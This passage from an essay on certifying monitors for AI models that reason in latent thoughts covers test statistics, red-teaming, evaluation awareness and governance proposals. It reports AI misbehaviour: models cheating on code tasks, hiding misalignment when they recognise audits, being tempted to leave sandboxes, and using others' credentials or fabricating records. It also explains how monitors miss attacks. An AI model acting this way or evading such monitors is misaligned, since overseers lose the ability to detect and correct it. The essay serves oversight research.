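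Some of this improvement comes from changes in behavior. The model trained against a monitor cheated in 86.3% of runs before the treatment and 26.6% after, mostly because it shifted to reasoning that already led to correct code. The recall figures before and after treatment therefore describe different sets of cheating runs. A recall of 37.4% is also much too low for a safety case. Anwar and colleagues tested controlled models and left open whether the gains would survive further training or carry over to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

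Other methods use a monitor or judge more directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three of them, including rewards based on separate judgments of the reasoning and the answer. Each can improve measured monitorability across several models and monitors. However, using a judge in the reward brings back the risk of training the model to satisfy the judge. Taylor reports that many experts think training-based methods could become a central part of oversight with enough effort, but that experts disagree about whether the results would carry over to deployment.

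### Could it work for latent thoughts?

Encouragingly, the probes in the last row of the table, which read latent states, improved by 3 to 9 points on all three safety benchmarks, even though the reward for informativeness applied only to the written reasoning. So training for readable text can also make the latent states more useful to a monitor.

However, the reward doesn't transfer directly to continuous thoughts. It compares different chains of thought for the same prompt, but a Coconut model always produces the same thoughts for a given prompt. Every output would be as likely under its own thoughts as under the average, so the reward would always be ln 1, or zero. A developer could add random noise to the thoughts, or compare thoughts from slightly different prompts, but would have to show that the method still works.

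A harder problem is that the reward favors information even if no one can read it. Anwar and colleagues divide a practical monitor's error into an information gap, which arises when the monitor can't interpret the reasoning, and an elicitation error, which arises when it misjudges what the reasoning implies. They expect elicitation error to dominate for current models that reason in text. The information gap would probably dominate for continuous thoughts. In theory, a developer can close this gap by using the model itself as the interpreter, because the model already maps its own thoughts to outputs. The sandbox replays described earlier do this, but they take a lot of compute and reveal a plan only if the copies carry it out.

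Training a decoder jointly with the model, as in SIM-CoT, adds the missing pressure to make latent thoughts translatable into words. Developers could combine this with a reward for informative thoughts, so that the thoughts both predict the output and can be decoded into language. But because the model and decoder would learn together, they could converge on translations that are fluent but wrong. The developer would need another reader, built from different data and kept out of the training, and should count the method as a success only if that reader's recall also improves.

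## Tests that could demonstrate the required properties

A developer that has built a latent-thought monitor and kept it out of the model's training still has to show that the monitor works. A sensible test program starts with recorded cases and uses the monitor to guard a live model only at the end. How much the program can prove depends largely on how many different cases of harm the developer can collect.

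### Deciding in advance what counts as passing

Before anyone sees a result, the developer should write down which versions of the model and monitor it will test, the score that triggers a flag, the kinds of harm the test covers and the number of cases. It should set separate limits for recall and the false-positive rate, because a combined score such as g-mean² lets a good result on one make up for a poor result on the other. It also has to define what counts as a miss. If the safety case assumes the monitor will prevent a theft, a flag that arrives after the agent has copied the customer records is a miss.

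The plan should also limit how many times the developer can retake the test after a failure, and require the developer to report every attempt. Suppose the standard is no misses in 300 harmful cases. A monitor with just under 99% recall has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can draw 300 new cases and try again after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%.

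Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for AI companies to publish some of these decisions. Each company would state what evidence it would need to conclude that a new architecture doesn't make its models harder to monitor, and how it plans to trade performance against monitorability. Outside researchers could then dispute the criteria before the company has invested heavily in the design.

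### How many cases it takes

If a monitor misses a share q of harmful cases, it catches n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

To demonstrate 99.99% recall, a developer needs to test the monitor on about 30,000 cases without a miss. A monitor with a miss rate above 0.0001 would have less than a 5% chance of achieving this.

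| Recall to demonstrate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 32 | 51 |
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The response policy therefore affects the size of the test. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, ending all attempts at the first flag lowered the required recall from 99.99% to 99%, which would cut the test from 30,000 cases to 300.

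To have a good chance of passing, a monitor also needs much better recall than the test is meant to demonstrate. A monitor with exactly 99.99% recall would get through 30,000 cases without a miss only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, a monitor could miss no more than about one case in 285,000. Recall doesn't need to be as high if the test is larger and allows some misses. With 170,000 cases and up to ten misses allowed, a monitor that misses one case in 24,000 would have a 90% chance of passing.

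Collecting that many harmful cases is difficult, and it gets harder as models behave better. In Siren, an Anthropic test that tempts models to leave a weakened sandbox, the company's newest models misbehaved in only 0.6% to 1.6% of runs, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). At a rate of 1%, a developer would need 3 million runs to collect 30,000 harmful ones. The developer would probably use instructed behavior and planted flaws instead, and accept the labeling errors that come with them.

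### Why near-copies don't count

The 3/n rule requires independent cases. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios but only 26 distinct environments. If a monitor caught the harmful act in every scenario, the rule would give an upper limit of about 0.2% on its miss rate. But if the scenarios in each environment were so similar that the monitor would catch all or none of them, the developer would have only 26 independent cases, and the limit would be about 11%. Anthropic designed Siren to study how models behave, but a developer certifying a monitor would have to account for similarity between scenarios.

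Most near-copies fall somewhere between these extremes. If a test has N cases in groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between misses within a group, the effective number of cases is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios, makes 100 versions of each, and the monitor catches all 30,000.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
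|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 590 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same scenario makes the result 11 times weaker. The developer can't estimate this correlation from a test with no misses, because every case has the same outcome. It could instead check how well the monitor's score on one version of a scenario predicts its score on another. Without that check, the developer should count each scenario only once.

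Rewording test cases is a poor way to add variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Researchers trained one copy of a small model to resist 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy to resist 4,282 from a second tool. Against new attacks, the copy trained on the larger set did worse, failing on up to 19 of 40 tasks compared with 11. The researchers blame this partly on the tools reusing a few tricks in new words. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording. The comparison is small and concerns training cases rather than test cases, but a developer that counted reworded test cases as different would make the same mistake.

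Rerunning a task adds even less, especially with a Coconut model, which repeats the same continuous thoughts. New cases need a different plan, target or set of permissions.

### Kinds of harm the monitor has never seen

Hopkins and colleagues' detectors had trouble with new kinds of lie, which suggests that no number of cases can make up for a missing kind of harm. To test for this, a developer with examples of 20 kinds of harm can train the monitor on 19, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind. The developer should report the result for every kind, because an average could hide one that the monitor nearly always misses.

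If the monitor does well on all 20 kinds of harm, the 95% upper limit on the share of new kinds it would mostly miss is still about 14%. Testing 10,000 more cases of the same 20 kinds would not change that figure. The true share could be higher than 14% because the calculation treats the 20 kinds as a random sample of the harm a deployed model might attempt, whereas developers choose kinds they have already thought of.

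### Flaws that the monitor's builders don't know about

A monitor's builders can tune it to flaws they know about, even unintentionally. An auditing game prevents this by dividing the work between two teams. One team trains several model organisms with hidden flaws and some control models without them. The other hands over a finished monitor, which then runs unchanged on all the models. The first team reveals which models have which flaws only after the results are in. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

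The control models also need extra training, on some harmless habit. Otherwise a probe might detect only the traces of recent training but appear to detect the flaw.

Redwood Research considers a model organism realistic if it is at least as hard to audit as current production models and misbehaves in ways that ordinary training could plausibly cause. It concedes that such a model may be hard to build while still knowing the correct explanation for its misbehavior. It also proposes that human auditors explain what each model does wrong, what motivates it, when it happens and what training caused it. These questions are a good test of a verbalizer because a probe can't answer them.

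Taylor thinks that testers today can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it, but suspects that current conditions are unusually easy. The number of games also limits how much the results can show. Ten flawed models with 3,000 tasks each are closer to ten independent cases than to 30,000. Even if the monitor caught all ten, the upper limit on the share of such flaws it would miss would be 26%, at 95% confidence.

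### Comparing latent thoughts with text

A developer that gives up written reasoning also has to test whether doing so made monitoring worse. Ferreira and colleagues made the closest published comparison, using four versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One answers without reasoning, and one writes out its reasoning. The other two, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT, reason in six continuous thoughts.

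The monitor had to detect whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer, as in the earlier test of the decoder's text. To get the ground truth, the researchers asked each question with and without the hint. The hint always suggested the correct answer, because a model that repeats a wrong suggestion has almost certainly copied it, and a monitor could detect that from the answer alone.

At first, the four models responded differently to hints. On grade-school math, the hint raised the no-reasoning model's accuracy from 25.5% to 47.5% but lowered SIM-CoT's from 56.1% to 29.5%. Any difference in monitoring might have come from how often the models used hints. The researchers therefore trained all four to rely on hints, and saved a new version whenever the hint's effect had grown by more than 3 percentage points. Three training runs per model gave roughly six to ten versions each. By the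 end, every model gave the suggested answer at least 93% of the time, and accuracy without hints had hardly changed.

The monitors received only the run with the hint. The simplest flagged every answer that matched the hint, and its AUROC on new data was between 0.56 and 0.67. The table shows results for two better monitors, averaged over the saved versions. The text monitor, a language model trained for the task, read the answer plus any written reasoning or, for the latent models, the words that the logit lens produced from their thoughts. The probe read the latent states at the answer. In each cell, the first figure is for familiar data and was calculated from the published drops, and the second is for a new set of questions.

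| How the model reasons | Math, text monitor | Math, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| In writing | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| In thoughts (CODI) | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| In thoughts (SIM-CoT) | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.53 |

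On familiar math questions, the latent models were nearly as easy to monitor as the model that wrote out its reasoning. The written reasoning helped on these questions because it often contradicted the answer. The model's last calculation disagreed with its answer 79% of the time when it had relied on the hint, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model could usually write something plausible to support the hinted answer, and the corresponding figures were 26% and 7%. When the researchers paired the common-sense answers that relied on hints with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which suggests that it depends heavily on visible contradictions.

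Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. The results on familiar data support this, but on new common-sense questions, scores fell by 0.14 to 0.25 for monitors of the latent models, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for monitors of the model that reasons in writing. The SIM-CoT probe did barely better than guessing. The lack of text can't fully explain these drops, since scores for monitors of the model without any reasoning fell by only 0.04 to 0.06. But a safety case has to cover unfamiliar situations, so the losses on new questions matter more than the good results on familiar data.

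The study falls well short of testing for harmful intent. It covers one small base model, two training methods and a single kind of hint, which the researchers had taught the models to rely on. Copying an answer requires no planning. The best probe read the model's states as the model gave its answer, so in an agent it might be able to block an action but would give little earlier warning. The researchers report AUROC, not recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

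A developer comparing a latent-thought monitor with a chain-of-thought monitor should test both on agents' tasks, give both the agent's actions, and measure recall at the false-positive rate planned for deployment. The developer should also set the largest acceptable loss of recall before testing. Suppose that in 1,000 matched pairs of harmful runs, the chain-of-thought monitor alone catches 40 cases and the latent-thought monitor alone catches 20. The latent-thought monitor's recall is then 2 percentage points lower, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the largest acceptable loss were 3 points, the developer would need more cases before claiming parity, because the range extends beyond that limit.

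### Determined opposition

The 3/n rule assumes that test cases are a fair sample of what the monitor will face. A model trying to avoid detection would favor the cases the monitor handles worst, so the developer also needs a red team, a group that tries to defeat the monitor. Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how well the testers had prepared their attacks. A developer that reports a low miss rate therefore has to argue that a stronger red-team effort would not have raised it.

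Redwood Research recommends testing at several levels of effort, from simply telling the model to evade the monitor to training it to do so, because a model that is only told to evade the monitor might deliberately do it badly. The developer should publish the miss rate at each level, along with the time and computing power the red team used. A miss rate that keeps rising with effort is a clear warning, while a flat rate is weaker evidence that the monitor is robust, since the red team may just have lacked a good idea.

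Some of this work can be automated. OpenAI gives auditor agents considerable computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. The agents change the tasks and environments, adapting each attempt to the model's last response. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behavior they find. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Such cases are useful for testing a latent-thought monitor because nobody told the model to do those particular things.

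### When the model suspects a test

In 96% of runs of one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. At such rates, a developer can't assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, although a model may consider whether it is being tested without believing it or acting on it.

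Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. By contrast, OpenAI's models prone to metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in the test. OpenAI still found its test useful for comparing models, because models that scored better on it also tended to do better in production.

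Developers don't always report how much test awareness changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little or no estimate of the resulting change in behavior.

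A latent-thought monitor could also end up detecting the model's suspicion that it is being tested instead of harmful thoughts, because it reads both. Suppose all the harmful cases come from test environments, where the model suspects a test 96% of the time, and the harmless cases come from ordinary use, where it does so 1% of the time. A monitor that detected only this suspicion would score 96% recall with a 1% false-positive rate, but in deployment it would catch about 1% of harmful acts.

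To rule this out, the developer needs harmless tasks set in the same test environments as the harmful ones. The developer should also report recall separately for runs with no sign of test awareness. If 96% of 30,000 harmful cases show awareness, only 1,200 remain. If the monitor misses none of those, the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.25%, which supports a claim of 99.75% recall rather than 99.99%.

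Sorting the runs in this way is harder when the thoughts are vectors, since the model never writes its suspicion down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with awareness that models don't put in writing. With a continuous-thought model, evaluators would also need a reliable way to read those internals. The developer would then rely on one latent reader to validate the test of another, so the two should at least be built using different data and methods.

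A model's awareness of being tested weakens evidence from good behavior more than evidence from bad behavior. Redwood Research argues that if a model can recognize an audit and hide its misalignment during it, testers shouldn't expect to catch it. It suggests measuring those abilities to decide how far to trust a clean assessment. Bad behavior remains informative even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief, and they recommend treating bad behavior in such cases as important evidence of misalignment.

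### A limited deployment

After these tests, the developer can release the model to a few users, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve any irreversible action. Real work has fewer artificial cues than a test, and it shows whether the monitor covers every copy of the model and whether staff respond in time.

A release is also a good way to measure false alarms. Suppose it handles 300,000 trajectories in 30 days and the monitor flags 240 of them. Because nearly all trajectories are harmless, the false-positive rate is below 0.1% even if the developer counts every flag as a false alarm.

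Recall is harder to measure because harmful cases are rare. If one trajectory in a million is harmful, the same release would take about 82 years to produce 300 harmful cases. OpenAI points out that safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next. When someone finds real misbehavior, the developer should examine it closely. Redwood Research proposes checking how fully the model's chain of thought spells out the decision and the plan, paying most attention to the largest steps left unwritten. The equivalent for latent thoughts is to check whether the monitor's score rose before the act and whether a verbalizer described the plan correctly.

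Replaying real work can add to the evidence. OpenAI has different models continue the same de-identified production conversations, while another model simulates their tools' responses. The tasks are more realistic than those in most tests, although errors in the simulated responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested. A continuous-thought model would start such a replay with the text of the conversation but without the thoughts it would have had during the earlier steps, so the developer would have to check that its behavior matched live use.

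### Changes that should trigger a retest

These results apply only to one model, one monitor and one way of using them. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Environments that seemed realistic to an older model may also look artificial to a newer one.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Any further training of the model | Recall on a set of known cases, and the false-positive rate |
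| An architecture with much greater opaque serial depth, or agents that exchange latent states | Everything |
| New tools, permissions or types of customer | Kinds of harm that the change makes possible, then a limited deployment |
| More continuous thoughts per task | The false-positive rate on whole trajectories |
| A new monitor or threshold | Recall and the false-positive rate, on unused cases |
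| A harmful act that the monitor missed | Similar acts, to find out how large the blind spot is |
| Signs that the model recognizes tests more often | Every test that used the environments it recognizes |

Redwood Research suggests regular outside reviews of monitorability, such as every six months, and possibly also whenever a new architecture or training method produces a near-frontier model with significantly greater opaque serial depth. The reviews would include models used only for internal research.

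A developer can't repeat the whole test program after every small update, so it needs a shorter test to decide when to run the full one. A set of 300 varied cases would almost certainly reveal a fall in recall from 99.99% to 95%, because the monitor would miss about 15 of them. But if recall fell only to 99.9%, the monitor would still catch all 300 about three times in four, even though its miss rate had risen tenfold. A safety case that depends on 99.99% recall therefore needs the full test again after any training that could affect the monitor.

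Tests can themselves be faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how one faulty scenario at Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations, led to incidents at several of its customers. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 evaluation runs to find the three cases in which its models had reached real systems. The commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a record of the version and configuration it used. With such records, a developer could identify which of its monitor's results came from a faulty environment and repeat only those tests.

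## Who sets the standard and what happens if it is not met

Tests can measure how well a latent-thought monitor works, but someone has to decide whether it works well enough for developers to give up readable reasoning. Currently, each developer mostly decides for itself. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the results of the company's safety reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

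### What the companies have said

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, has published the closest thing to a shared rule. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends preferring architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer "similar levels of insight". According to the brief, these methods could eventually replace or exceed chain-of-thought monitoring, but "do not yet meet this bar".

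Other considerations can override this norm. The Forum's example is a developer that rejects an algorithm because it would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That is an easy case, and the brief gives no rule for cases where the gain in capability is large. The brief also sets a standard of parity with text monitoring, but doesn't specify whether that means the best there has been or the weaker kind available today.

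OpenAI's commitment is closer to an absolute standard. According to The Stack, OpenAI said when it released Astra that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalizes. The statement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI is to it.

Alignment generalizes if a model's good behavior in training carries over to new situations. The exception for this case means that OpenAI could accept weaker monitoring without a better monitor, provided it had other evidence that the model behaves well. That evidence would be hard to get. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalization and thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. He hopes to combine CoT monitoring with monitors that directly access a model's internals, and promises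 that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), Anthropic is also discussing moving beyond CoT monitoring. Anthropic already uses autoencoders in pre-release audits, but on models that still reason in text. Those audits don't show that Anthropic would consider such tools sufficient on their own.

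### A threshold based on monitorability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests a first limit that nobody would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as "a successor to CoT monitors". Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that the criteria for crossing the first limit should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

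The limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's internal code. Assuming natural logs, a value of x means that the model assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of e^(−x).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
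| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Perplexity matters for monitoring because models that predict text better can also do more without writing down their reasoning. draganover consistently finds this relationship and calls on all frontier developers to publish their own figures for it, as OpenAI has done.

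But perplexity has serious gaps as a threshold. Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The score also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and most of the progress between them came from later training. A developer could take a finished base model and train it to reason in continuous thoughts, much as Coconut does, without changing the base model's score. A monitorability requirement therefore has to apply to changes in how a model reasons, even when its perplexity crosses no new threshold.

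OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A usable milestone for a latent-thought monitor would have to be at least as specific as the pass criteria a developer should set before a test.

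### What outsiders could verify

In September 2026, just after the dispute over Astra's architecture, Redwood Research proposed a three-part way for outsiders to follow these decisions.

Each company would publish a verified report of the rough distribution of opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without readable output, across its models. The report would cover every general-purpose model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Ideally, it would include the deepest model in more than trivial use and the models that employees use most. To avoid revealing its design, a company could give its figures as multiples of an open model's depth, calculated the same way.

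The outside verifiers might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if they could also report false statements to the verifier. This would probably work well for detecting a change to continuous thoughts, since it could multiply depth by a thousand and many engineers would know about it. Interviews would be less reliable for settling a dispute over a factor of two in depth.

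Depth also misses some communication between agents. If one agent receives part of another's internal memory, the total depth may rise only slightly, even though the agents can now exchange information that people can't read. Ideally, companies would therefore disclose whether their agents communicate through latent states or store shared memories in them.

Another measure is how much a new architecture improves silent reasoning compared with general ability. Redwood Research suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a 10-point rise in the overall score has usually come with a 6-point rise in the score without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raises the overall score by 10 points and the score without a chain of thought by 15, general progress explains only 6 of those 15 points, and the other 9 are a warning sign that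 the architecture itself improves silent reasoning. The models would need substantial fine-tuning before the test so that their scores reflect what they can do without a chain of thought.

The company would share evidence, including its own assessment of how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check whether the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate.

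In a **published architecture policy**, the company would explain which designs it thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning and set out the evidence requirements and trade-offs described earlier. It would also disclose roughly what share of its research computing power and how many researchers it devotes to such designs.

The proposal would require companies to reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood Research considers justified by the public interest. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has objected to disclosures of this kind on safety grounds, arguing in response to the press reports about Astra that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up. Reporting only relative depth would reduce that risk. A bigger limitation is that the proposal requires companies to disclose their decisions but does not restrict what they decide, so a company could comply fully and still choose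 an architecture that nobody can monitor.

### Does modest recurrence matter?

Some researchers think critics overreacted to Astra. An AI researcher who posts as xuan argued that a small number of loops is no more objectionable than a few extra layers, since the model keeps its chain of thought. Xuan would be more worried by a design that did the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is also not too worried about twice the depth of GPT-4, but thinks a gradual move toward many loops would be very bad.

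Comparing loops to extra layers is fair for a model that loops twice. But loops need no extra weights, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence. That is a good reason to agree on a maximum number of loops while models still use few, without treating every loop as a breach.

Pachocki argues that CoT monitoring will decline even if nobody changes the architecture, because models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are gaining control over the reasoning they do write. He adds that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use. Developers have to supervise those outputs, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.

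If he is right, banning recurrence won't be enough to save CoT monitoring. Recurrence could still do harm, because its effect can add to that of better prediction, as draganover points out. A developer whose monitor is already losing recall is less able to accept a design that would lower recall further.

Achiam goes further, arguing that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a principle of long-term safety and that strategies built on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break something useful before there is a replacement. Shavit has the better argument about what to do now, since neither probes nor verbalizers can yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Achiam's point is still a strong reason to develop latent-thought monitors while models reason in text, when researchers can compare the monitors' output with the written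 reasoning.

Matching CoT monitoring may not show that a new monitor is good. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, interpretability-based monitors would match or beat CoT monitors on every measure. Greenblatt replied that this could happen because CoT monitoring had lost nearly all its value.

### Agreements and laws

Whether companies keep readable reasoning voluntarily depends largely on what they have to give up. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought to look good. Delaney, Guest and Araujo apply the idea to architecture in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They warn that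 models that don't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each might abandon it for fear of losing to the others.

The size of the tax affects whether a developer has a financial reason to keep readable reasoning. As an invented example, suppose readable reasoning prevents an average of $2 billion of harm a year, and the developer would bear 10% of that harm, or $200 million. If readable reasoning costs the developer $100 million a year, it has a financial reason to keep it. If the cost is $300 million, it has a financial reason to switch, even though society would lose a net $1.7 billion a year.

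An agreement between companies could be enough if much of the $300 million came from losing customers to cheaper rivals. If those losses were $180 million, an agreement that everyone kept would reduce the cost to $120 million. If the whole $300 million were for computing power, an agreement wouldn't change the developer's incentives, and a government would have to require readable reasoning or make developers pay for more of the harm.

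Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, along with verification measures that could work for all three. Whatever the monitorability tax turns out to be, they recommend that developers improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

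No law or binding code appears to require a model's reasoning to be readable. The Stack notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging so that people can monitor risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A model that reasoned in vectors could still produce logs of its inputs, tool calls and outputs.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses two more sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that wrote a monitorability limit into its framework could be held to that limit. The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily, mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard but doesn't require it.

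The leading companies disagree about whether this should change. OpenAI's November 30 proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks self-regulation is insufficient and wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. In September, Pachocki also called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Any of these enforcers would still need a definition of adequate monitoring.

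### If no latent-thought monitor qualifies

A developer without a good enough monitor has several options, and it can combine them.

| Fallback | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning in text | Any savings that latent reasoning would bring | The text is becoming less informative |
| Cap the depth | The performance gained from more loops | Silent ability can still grow |
| Use a smaller model that thinks longer | More computing power and slower answers | It may be unable to do the hardest tasks |
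| Restrict access | Lost revenue and useful work | The developer's own staff may still use the model |
| Delay | Lost time, revenue and defensive uses | Rivals may continue |

**Keeping text** is the easiest fallback because frontier models already reason in text. The developer could add the training for informative reasoning that Anwar and colleagues tested, though this would require an extra training stage. But that training has only partly restored monitorability in models where it had been damaged, so the developer can't be sure that text will remain good enough to monitor.

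**A cap on depth** would rule out reasoning wholly in continuous thoughts but still allow modest looping. It would do less to limit the silent ability that models gain through ordinary progress. Astra's silent ability seems to have grown by a larger factor than its depth, and nobody has established how much of that growth came from depth, so the developer would also need to limit measured silent ability.

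Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that thinks longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly and be easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power overall. Suppose the smaller model has a quarter of the weights and needs six times as many tokens for a task. If computing power is proportional to weights times tokens, it uses 1.5 times as much as the larger model. The monitor also has six times as much text to read, so monitoring that took 20% of the larger model's computing power could now take 120%. The total would rise from 1.2 to 2.7 times what the larger model uses alone, or 2.25 times the original total. That may be acceptable for a few high-stakes tasks but not for everything.

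Restricting access compensates for a weaker monitor by reducing the number of harmful attempts. For example, if recall drops from 99.9% to 99%, cutting attempts from 1,000 to 100 keeps the average number of misses at one. If attempts are spread evenly across all use, the developer has to give up 90% of that use to make this cut. It gives up much less if it can identify and withdraw the few permissions that make serious harm possible.

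**Delay** gives researchers time to improve the monitor, and developers have sometimes accepted it. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier work after the incident and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It says, without giving a figure, that its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards. Delay can also reduce safety. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders need them against the dangers posed by other AI.

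A developer can reduce this burden by delaying only the move to latent reasoning and continuing to release models that reason in text. But if text monitoring falls below the required standard before a latent-thought monitor meets it, the developer will have to restrict or delay its text models too, unless it can make the safety case without relying on a monitor.
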